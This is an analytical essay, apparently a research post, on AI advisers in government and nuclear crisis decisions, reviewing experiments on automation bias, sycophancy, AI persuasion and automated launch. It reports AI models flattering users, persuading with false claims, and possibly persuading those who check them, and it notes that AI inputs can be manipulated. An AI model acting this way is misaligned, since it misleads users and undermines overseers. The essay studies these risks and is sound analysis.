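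Participants also switched more often on an AI's advice than on a human's when the adviser was described as still being tested, but the reverse was true when it was described as extensively tested. This matters for governments that adopt new systems in a hurry.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original nine-country sample who were about university age and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes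 to AI.

This is evidence against the worry that soldiers will do whatever a machine tells them. Cadets were also more likely to switch when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6% when it wasn't), while the public switched about equally often either way (11.7% and 11.4%). The description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right in this experiment, but it would in an army that tested its systems honestly.

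Kahn and colleagues also report that distrust was much more common than over-trust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably far too high. The researchers describe looking for cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they seem to have counted nearly every round with AI advice. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about 44% of those 1,180 rounds, or roughly 519, came with AI advice. The researchers counted 516. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice. The result on wrong advice is more reliable, because a cadet could switch to a wrong answer only after giving a right one.

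The cadets' better performance may not be due to their training. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause. Cadets could also check their answers by looking again at the wings and tail in a picture. Most advice a president receives, such as an assessment of whether Beijing is bluffing, is much harder to check.

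According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, an AI system's explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. An AI adviser that writes pages of reasoning may therefore gain a minister's trust without helping her find its mistakes.

A more accurate adviser can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officials may still be misled less often. If an adviser is wrong 10% of the time and officials catch half its errors, 5% of its advice misleads them. If it is wrong 1% of the time and they catch none of its errors, only 1% does. But nobody would catch those remaining errors, which might well come in unusual crises where the system has little track record.

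### Advisers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged against the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

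In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a franker one. Those who used the sycophantic AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, flattery affected people more strongly if they considered the adviser objective, as leaders may expect a machine to be. Disputes between governments resemble these personal conflicts in that the adviser may get mainly one side's account.

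Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result when they compared sycophantic AI with no AI. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or where the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect weakened when the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, but people were no further apart than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% had expected AI to push people apart.

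The likely reason is that a flattering chatbot still brings up facts and arguments the user had not considered. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. On questions of preference, confidence rose by 0.12, but nobody could check whether the decisions had improved. Many of a government's hardest choices are partly questions of preference, so a leader could become more confident without anyone knowing whether that confidence is justified.

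Other experiments also give mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models did not change people's views on four divisive political issues, but models explicitly told to flatter or challenge users sometimes did. They also cite Batista and Griffiths (2026), who found that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe.

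These findings are compatible, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still be worse than a frank one. Gooen's case depends on how AI compares with the advisers leaders have now, which neither of the two main studies tested. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with strangers who had no reason to flatter anyone, whereas a minister's staff depend on her for their jobs.

Leaders also have more control over their advisers than the participants did. Suppose a president thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival will back down. A frank AI adviser would agree with him in 80% of the cases where he is right and 20% of those where he is wrong, so its agreement should raise his confidence to 86% (0.48 ÷ 0.56). But suppose he has rejected two earlier versions as defeatist and kept one that agrees in 90% of the cases where he is right and 60% of those where he is wrong. Its agreement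 should raise his confidence only to 69% (0.54 ÷ 0.78), but he will feel 86% sure if he still thinks it is frank.

An objection from either adviser should lower his confidence to 27%. But the frank adviser objects in 80% of the cases when his view is wrong, and the one he picked objects in only 40%. He therefore misses half of the warnings the frank adviser would have given him, and becomes more confident in his mistaken view instead.

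A leader may do this unintentionally, because he finds one system more helpful than another or because his staff put his known views into the request. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants in their experiment considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. Public demand may therefore limit flattery in commercial products, but a leader's private system only has to satisfy him.

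In a nuclear crisis, false confidence could be disastrous. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI could make leaders believe an enemy's nuclear forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. His argument is about future systems and is not based on an experiment.

Leaders in a weak position may be the most attracted to AI advisers. Board Agenda's *Why insecure leaders trust algorithms over advisers* (2019) describes three experiments by Ingvild Müller Seljeseth, a psychologist at BI Norwegian Business School, in which more than 500 business students played leaders. Students with secure positions were more willing to take advice from other people when estimating the number of peas in a jar. Those at risk of losing their positions were more willing to follow an algorithm when forecasting share prices, but resisted human advice, even from a prominent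 expert. Seljeseth thinks this is because people don't see a machine as a competitor.

Students guessing share prices are a poor substitute for a president facing a coup. But if the pattern holds for real leaders, AI could influence some who listen to nobody else, which would support Gooen's case. It could also give leaders a reason to stop consulting the people most likely to object. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) raises a similar concern about ordinary users, for whom the effect in its title develops over time.

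### An extra voice in the room

Governments usually make important decisions in groups, so the members' influence on one another also matters. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Technology and regional experts discussed how the US National Security Council might use AI during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan.

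Workshop participants thought that AI could weaken groupthink, the pressure within a group to agree, by suggesting unusual options or attacking the favoured plan. It could also strengthen groupthink if people assumed its judgement was best. One expert compared using AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because an intelligence analyst might hesitate to contradict him. The participants didn't measure how likely these outcomes were.

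Much may depend on when the group sees the AI's answer. Suppose five officials each judge a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| How the group decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| One official alone | 70% |
| All five defer to the AI | 80% |
| Majority of the five, without the AI | 84% |
| The five vote first, and the AI settles only 3–2 splits | 88% |

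The officials do worse when they defer to the AI than they would have done without it, even though it is better than any one of them. They do best when they reach their own judgements first. But real officials share briefings and assumptions, so their errors are rarely independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 70% of the time, and they would do better to defer to the AI.

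It is also unclear whether AI would give a staff more time to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues describe a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to help find targets. With it, twenty people performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly cut the wait for information from hours or days to minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to deliberate longer, but the system also helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

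AI might slow decisions at the top of government. The experts at the Carnegie workshop wanted to know how the AI had arrived at its military options before they trusted them, and to compare its advice with human specialists' advice. They also had to consider a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, and whether a person or a machine was making China's decisions. Delay can let an opponent take the initiative, but it can also give a president time to change his mind, as Kennedy did about bombing Cuba.

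An AI adviser could also shift power between agencies. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that the agencies with the most money will build the best systems, and that those systems will reflect their developers' assumptions. If the Pentagon owned the most capable adviser, military views might gain influence in a crisis, even if everyone regarded the AI as neutral.

### Who persuades whom

An agency that controls the AI could also use it to win arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can do this in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Most of the researchers were at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again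 after talking to a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics themselves. Coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, didn't significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to Save the Children more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

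The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters mostly because it wrote more. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could verify as they read. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up.

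The AI tried to change people's minds because the researchers had told it to. An AI advising a president would not normally have such instructions, so the study mainly shows how much influence whoever writes the instructions could have. That could be a chief of staff, the agency that owns the system or the company that supplies it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. They also warn that an AI with its own aims could persuade the people responsible for checking it.

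Officials may be harder to persuade than the participants, who were paid volunteers reading messages from strangers. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

The effects also faded. In follow-up surveys five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation may therefore have little influence on a decision that takes a year, such as a defence budget. But a president who orders an attack can't reverse it when the effect wears off, and a minister who consults a chatbot every day might renew the effect each time.

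### Arrangements that might help

Officials could write down their judgements before they see the AI's. This would preserve the independent votes in the example of the five officials and show when the AI had changed someone's mind. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to question an output and check it independently. That supports the idea only indirectly. Participants in the aircraft experiments and in Conlon and Schwardmann's study all gave an initial answer or leaning, so there was no comparison group to show whether answering first helped.

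People who have put a view in writing may also be reluctant to abandon it. Officials should not show the AI their written judgement, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot mostly argued for whichever view each participant's opening message favoured.

A government could also have one model always argue against whatever plan the group favours. American intelligence agencies have been developing a milder version, a system called REASON that points out missing evidence and weak arguments in analysts' reports. There is little evidence on whether a dissenting model would improve a cabinet's decisions. Telling a model to dissent may not be enough, as it wasn't for the simulated advisers in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame. Leaders may also stop reading the objections if they prefer agreeable systems, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did.

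Dissent can make decisions worse, too. In 1976 the CIA allowed a group of outside experts, Team B, to challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Team B's conclusions were much more alarming, and many of them turned out to be wrong. A dissenting AI that produced dozens of plausible claims a minute might persuade officials even when it was wrong.

Giving each agency its own model would address Chivvis and Kavanagh's concern that one department's system could dominate. If the State Department's model recommended talks and the Pentagon's recommended a strike, the president would at least see that the question was open. This argument has no experimental support. Each agency might tune its model to defend its own interests, and models from similar suppliers could still share errors. Richer agencies would probably still have better systems unless the government gave every agency equal access.

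There is more direct evidence for limiting how much the AI writes, and how fast. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, this removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, but participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points out of 100. A president might lose some of the new information that seems to make even sycophantic advice useful. A brief with ten claims, all of which staff had time to check, might keep much of that information while making the AI less able to overwhelm its readers. However, the experiment tested only one limit, so it can't show which limit is best.

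## When predictable decisions are the more dangerous ones

Predictability can make a government more dangerous. A rival who can foresee its replies may exploit them, and a state that reliably carries out its ruler's orders will carry out terrible ones too. Gooen expects AI to make governments more predictable and his critics fear the opposite, but both tend to assume that predictability is good.

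### A threat that leaves something to chance

During the Cold War, the United States wanted to deter Soviet attacks on its allies. A threat to answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war was hard to believe, because that war would have destroyed America as well. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) explained how such a threat could still work. A state can create a risk of a war that it would never choose, in effect telling its rival, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

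Thomas Schelling gives the example of a man and a woman in a rowing boat. If he threatens to drown them both unless she rows, she won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row, because it might tip over even though neither of them wants it to.

Suppose an attacker would gain 4 by taking a province, the defender would lose 10, and each would lose 100 in an all-out war. The defender would not choose war, losing 100 to save 10, and the attacker knows this. But a 5% risk of war is an expected loss of only 5, which the defender might accept if it would make the attacker withdraw. The attacker's expected payoff from going ahead is then 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2, so it does better not to attack.

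The risk has to be real. A government has to do something that makes events harder to control, such as widening the fighting or bringing in new weapons. As Schelling points out, it can't just announce that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. The risk also accumulates, so a 1% risk each week comes to 12% after three months and 41% after a year. Surviving the first month does not show that the risk was small.

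This is a problem for Gooen's argument. If AI made warning systems and chains of command so dependable that no crisis could get out of control, the fear of losing control would no longer restrain aggressors, and they might start more small wars. Nobody knows how many wars that fear has prevented. However, the chance in Schelling's threat comes mainly from the situation, such as a submarine captain losing radio contact, so a president with a perfectly consistent adviser would still face it.

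Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, gives a simpler reason to be unpredictable when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Choosing at random stops an adversary from working out the next move. A navy with one patrol boat and two straits will catch no well-informed smugglers if it always guards the northern strait, but it will catch half of them if it tosses a coin each night. An AI adviser could recommend the coin toss every time, so consistent advice can produce unpredictable conduct. An auditor who only asked the adviser which strait to guard tonight might wrongly mark it down for giving different answers.

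### Does it help to seem mad?

According to the madman theory, a threat that would sound absurd from a sensible leader is believable from one who might not care about the consequences. President Richard Nixon tried this in October 1969, when he ordered a secret nuclear alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to settle, but he got no visible concession.

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested the theory on leaders whom news reports had described as mad and found that seeming mad did not deter attacks. In her corrected results, which cover 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, other states were about 1.4 times as likely to start a military dispute with a leader who had a slight reputation for madness as with one who had none. A strong reputation raised the risk much more.

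McManus also looked at 759 cases in which a leader had already started a dispute. Targets were more likely to resist if that leader had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made them less likely to resist, but only when the leader's state held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military strength. The finding about strong reputations rests on only about 14 cases, and it disappeared when she averaged reputations over five or ten years. The finding on deterrence was much more robust, though other states may have attacked these leaders for the same conduct that earned them the reputation.

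She suggests that leaders who seem mad cannot make believable promises of peace. Giving in to one brings little safety, because he may attack again next year. MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work* reports a similar argument from Samuel Seitz, who adds that such leaders have trouble sending clear signals. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, is more favorable to the theory. He ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining abroad, but significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out.

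On balance this supports Gooen, since leaders would usually lose little if AI made them steadier. But these studies tested reputations for erratic judgement, not Schelling's argument, which holds even if both leaders are sane.

### Handing the threat to a machine

A leader can also make a threat more believable by giving up control over whether to carry it out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window has shown that he can't swerve. Similarly, even if launching nuclear weapons would be suicidal, a computer with orders to launch them will not hesitate unless someone programs it to.

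Suppose NATO thinks there is a 10% chance that a Russian president would carry out a nuclear threat himself, whereas an automatic system would certainly launch. Even if NATO thinks there is only a 30% chance that the system is switched on, its estimate of the probability of a launch rises from 10% to 37% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1).

The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, built to guarantee retaliation, is a partial precedent. It monitored sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use a fully automatic version to protect a conquest.

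They tested this with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike on Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, AI systems will launch automatically if they detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

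| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

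In the first study, the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. The scenario in that study stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. The second study left this statement out because a real system might have an override, and automation then had no clear effect on willingness to back down.

The politicians' answers don't fit the theory well. They became less willing to fight, even though they didn't think a nuclear strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Each politician also read both versions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing. All the participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. A real government would struggle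 to get such confirmation about software, so the effect in a real crisis could be smaller.

Even so, the experiments show a weakness in treating predictability as a measure of safety. An automatic launcher with a published rule would be extremely consistent, and outsiders would know exactly what it would do. But it would have launched real missiles in response to the false alarm of September 1983. Schelling notes that an automatic threat may be less risky in one respect, because a rival has less reason to test whether it is a bluff. But false alarms can still happen however carefully the rival behaves. The United States, China, Britain and France have publicly committed to human control, which would rule out such a launcher if they keep their commitments. Russia had made no such commitment when Schwartz and Horowitz wrote.

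### A rival with the same model

An AI adviser that never controls a weapon could still make a government easy to exploit. If the adviser runs on a commercial model, a rival can buy access to that model, describe a move it is considering, and ask a few hundred times how the government should respond. Nobody appears to have tested how well this would work, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a rival is considering seizing one of two islands. The empty island is worth 3 to the rival and the inhabited one is worth 6, but the rival would lose 10 if the government responded with force. A cautious rival guesses that the chance of force is 40% for either island, and a bold one guesses 20%. Both then consult the model, which recommends force in 5% of runs for the empty island and 90% for the inhabited one. Assume the government follows the model's advice. The table shows what the rivals would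 expect to gain.

| Rival's move | Cautious rival's guess | Bold rival's guess | Either rival, using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seize the empty island | −2.2 | 0.4 | 2.35 |
| Seize the inhabited island | −0.4 | 2.8 | −8.4 |

The cautious rival does nothing if it has to guess how the government will respond, but it learns from the model that it can probably take the empty island without a fight. The forecast has made a peaceful neighbour aggressive and raised the government's risk of war from zero to 5%. The rival could do the same with the next island.

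The bold rival would have invaded the inhabited island, with a 90% chance of meeting force. It recognizes this mistake from the model's forecast and takes the empty island instead, so the chance of war falls to 5%. Whether a shared model makes war more or less likely therefore depends partly on whether rivals tend to overestimate or underestimate a government's resolve. If leaders are as overconfident as Kahneman and Renshon think, many would make the bold rival's mistake, and better forecasts would prevent wars.

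Forecasts could also calm two sides that are afraid of each other. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examined how a small fear of attack might grow because each side also fears the other's fear. In a much simpler model than his, each side starts with a 5% fear of attack and adds 0.8 times the other side's fear. Both fears then settle at 25% (5% ÷ (1 − 0.8)). If each side could see that the other's adviser firmly opposed striking first, and the starting fear fell to 1%, both would settle at 5%.

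In practice, the rival would not have the government's secret brief or know whether the government's leader would take the advice. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers a lot, and a model may recommend a bluff, as models often did in wargames. But the rival could try hundreds of plausible briefs and look for a move that drew a weak response under nearly all of them. It could also try to shape what the government's system reads. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that developers have found it very hard to stop opponents from influencing AI by manipulating its inputs.

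A government could protect itself with a private model or secret instructions. It could also respond at random, but to deter either rival from taking the empty island, it would have to use force at least 24% of the time, which is a lot for such a small stake. Sanctions would work better if they were certain to follow and made the rival lose 4, since the island is worth only 3. The government's mistake was to respond weakly, because a predictable response invites aggression only if the rival would still come out ahead.

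### Officials who can refuse

Inside a state, predictability helps whoever gives the orders. One reader who replied to *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* pointed out that policymakers now depend on thousands of officials to carry out their policies and to supply most of their information. The reader thought this dependence keeps some truly horrible ideas from becoming policy. If AI did the officials' work, a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

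Suppose an order has to pass through ten officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing it or delaying it until it lapses. The chance that at least one will stop it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the ten, the chance falls to 19%. In 1974, as Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. An AI system built to obey the president would have carried out any such order without checking with Schlesinger.

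Gooen doubted that large bureaucracies keep leaders honest. In his experience, small ones often behave better, and start-ups tend to get worse as they grow. The reader answered that successful start-ups begin with unusually good leaders, who make up a smaller share of the company as it hires, whereas governments are not selected this way and depend on the checks they have inherited. Gooen replied that AI would augment officials and help auditors check on leaders, and that he could imagine governments employing more people.

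Both have a point. Officials also obstruct good policies, and if they stopped orders at random, the ten in the example would block 65% of vaccination programmes too. Their power to refuse protects people only if they use it more often against bad orders than good ones. Gooen's auditors could be a better check, but a ruler who wants fewer obstacles has little reason to appoint them. Gooen accepts that outside pressure would be critical. A law could require a government to keep human officials in the most dangerous posts, but the government would always be tempted to save money by replacing them.

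Another reader had the opposite worry, that AI oversight would be too strict. Politicians tell small lies to broker compromises, and a naive system might expose one of these lies just before they signed a treaty. Gooen replied that governments could introduce such systems gradually and choose where to use them, and that he would be glad to see much less lying.

### Bad aims that last

The fear is greater when AI replaces soldiers. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman argues that democracies survive partly because people in the security forces would refuse to join a coup, and that AI could suddenly replace many of those people. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a country is extremely unstable if all its military equipment follows the same general's instructions.

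Shulman proposes building AI systems that refuse to take part in a coup, and requiring broad agreement, such as a supermajority, before anyone can change their rules. Consistency would then be an advantage, because a system that reliably refused would be a stronger check than ten officials who each might refuse. But the same reliability would help a ruler who managed to rewrite the rules, so Shulman wants several political factions to be able to audit them.

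A regime could also use AI to choose and shape officials. Shulman imagines a ruling party that sets a loyalty index and has an AI system maximize officials' scores. People who sincerely believe the party line score best, so over time believers fill the senior posts. They then choose policies and successors based on their beliefs, and officials compete to appear more loyal than their colleagues. The system gradually removes anyone who could tell the leaders they were wrong, even if the leaders never intended to deceive themselves.

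Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system even though he thought much of it was terrible, and he was unwilling to use violence to hold the Soviet Union together. That surprised almost everyone. A good enough loyalty index would have ended his career decades earlier and made Soviet policy more predictable. Shulman sees only limited remedies for regimes committed to such methods. Researchers can warn leaders that they may delude themselves, and foreign companies can refuse to supply the models, but anyone can use a powerful model once its developer releases it openly.

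Democratic governments can give AI their own biases. In *AI in Government*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk unofficially led. The department intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help remove obsolete or duplicate rules neutrally, as people in Ireland have done without AI. But they call the AI in the American project "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda" because the project's supporters openly wanted deregulation.

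An elected government is entitled to deregulate, and voters may have wanted it to. Schneier and Sanders's objection matters most when officials present the tool's output as impartial analysis. Thousands of civil servants reviewing 200,000 rules would disagree with one another, and some would defend rules the government wanted to drop. A single tool could apply its sponsors' preference to every rule, and its consistency might make the results look objective. Schneier and Sanders recommend more disclosure, legal limits and independent inspectors. They also report that the administration fired independent inspectors general, so these protections work only if a government cannot easily remove them.

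### Which surprises to prevent

Governments should therefore aim to reduce catastrophic surprises rather than all variation. They should be as predictable as possible about refusing illegal orders and not launching weapons on an unconfirmed warning. Unpredictable patrols do them no harm, but they may lose a lot if no official can ever say no.

The hardest trade-off, which Schelling identified, is that the danger of an accidental catastrophe may deter smaller attacks, so reducing that danger may invite them. In the earlier example, a war was ten times as bad for the defender as losing a province. Cutting the risk of war from 2% a year to 1% would then be worthwhile unless it led to the loss of more than one extra province every ten years. If nuclear war is a thousand times as bad as losing a province, that threshold rises to ten extra provinces a year.

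## What tests could decide the question

Almost all studies of AI in war and crisis decisions have tested models alone or people individually. Very few have given expert teams the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compared their decisions. That comparison could settle much of the dispute if both sides say beforehand which results would count against them.

### Results that would count for each side

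If teams with an AI adviser agreed more often, Gooen could call that steadiness and his critics could call it a shared mistake. Daniel Kahneman promoted a remedy for such disputes, called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and commit to their predictions. They might agree on something like this:

| Question | Measurement | Result for Gooen | Result for his critics |
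|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI advice reduce scatter? | How often two teams facing the same crisis choose the same response | Teams agree more, even with different models | Teams agree more only when they share a model |
| Does it prevent extreme choices? | Share of games with severe escalation, such as nuclear use | The share falls | The share rises, even if typical choices become milder |
| Can outsiders foresee a government's next move? | Brier scores of forecasters who see only public information | Forecasts improve | Forecasts get no better |
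| Can outsiders foresee how a crisis ends when both sides have AI? | The same forecasters' scores on the outcome of the whole game | Forecasts improve | Forecasts get worse |

The experiment could support Gooen's view about single moves and his critics' view about outcomes. A large study that found no difference on any measure would count against both views.

### The missing experiment

Researchers would ask teams of national security experts to manage the same set of crises, and randomly assign each team no help, a human staff, an AI adviser, or an AI adviser plus another AI that argues against whatever the team favours.

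The test includes a group with extra human staff because any extra help might improve a team's decisions. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a 2023 game in which GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a public communications strategy that the human players had not considered. The players said they would probably have adopted many of these ideas if an AI or their own staff had raised them. Without a human-staff group, researchers would credit the AI with all of that benefit.

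Each team would first play a scripted rival, so that every team faced the same moves. This would give a clean measure of scatter, but no feedback loop can develop against a script. In a later stage, teams would therefore play each other, with AI on neither side, one side or both. Where both sides had AI, half the pairs would use the same model and half would use different models, to test for correlated error.

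The researchers would also have to control what each team knew about its rival's AI. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. Knowing that a rival uses AI could therefore cause escalation regardless of what the AI recommends.

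### How many games it would take

Suppose 20% of unaided games end in severe escalation and AI advice cuts this to 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist. The number of games needed in each arm (a group that gets the same kind of help) is then roughly

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

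where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for a 5% risk and an 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 games per arm and 800 for all four. The number depends heavily on how common severe escalation is and how much the AI changes it.

| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Games per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
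| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |

The 48 expert teams that Lamparth and colleagues recruited are a large sample for this field. If researchers split 48 teams evenly between AI and no AI, they would fail to detect even a fall in an outcome's rate from 20% to zero about 46% of the time. If each team had four or five experts and played once, 800 games would require about 3,600 experts.

Each team could play several crises, but one team's games resemble each other, so each extra game adds less information. If every team played four crises and the correlation between its results was 0.1, the researchers would need 1.3 times as many games (1 + 3 × 0.1) as they would if each team played only one. That is 260 games per arm but only 65 teams per arm, or about 1,200 experts in the whole study. The researchers would have to shuffle the order of the crises, since players learn as they go.

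Measuring scatter takes far fewer teams than measuring extreme choices. If researchers scored each response on a severity scale and the scores followed a bell curve, about 50 teams per arm would usually be enough to detect a one-third fall in the standard deviation. Researchers would probably have results on scatter long before they had results on extreme choices.

### Studies that have begun part of it

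No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Jaffer and Jones came closest. At George Mason University, a committee of people and a committee simulated by GPT-4 managed the same Taiwan crisis in separate games, with staff playing China. The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. The simulated committee mostly tried to limit the confrontation. China backed down in the human committee's game, but in the simulated committee's game it attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion.

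This is a useful warning against assuming the milder adviser is safer, but it is very weak evidence. Each committee played only once. If China's players attacked half the time regardless of what their opponent did, two games would still end differently half the time. Americans played China, and they were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. GPT-4 also replaced the committee instead of advising it, and Jaffer and Jones call for games in which AI assists people.

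*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes crisis games in 2023 that randomly assigned 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of their rival's AI capabilities, and the other was told that these were unknown. The two groups' strategies did not differ significantly, and CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own". That conclusion is much too strong. The players had no AI adviser, and with about 15 people in each group, the games had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, such as 20% in one group against 70% in the other. The players in each group also talked to one another, so they were not 29 independent cases.

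Some newer studies cover other parts of the design. National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which people played NATO members against a Russian team run by AI, so only one side had AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compares advice labelled as coming from one AI, two AIs or a human expert, but its participants made forecasts in the role of city managers. *AI-nuclear integration* summarizes an undergraduate thesis in which individuals received an AI's warning in a situation like Petrov's.

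Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls for simplified games that people can play dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI decision support. This is almost exactly the missing experiment. His doctoral research at the University of Leicester uses this method, according to the European Leadership Network's *Peter Rautenbach*, but he does not appear to have published results.

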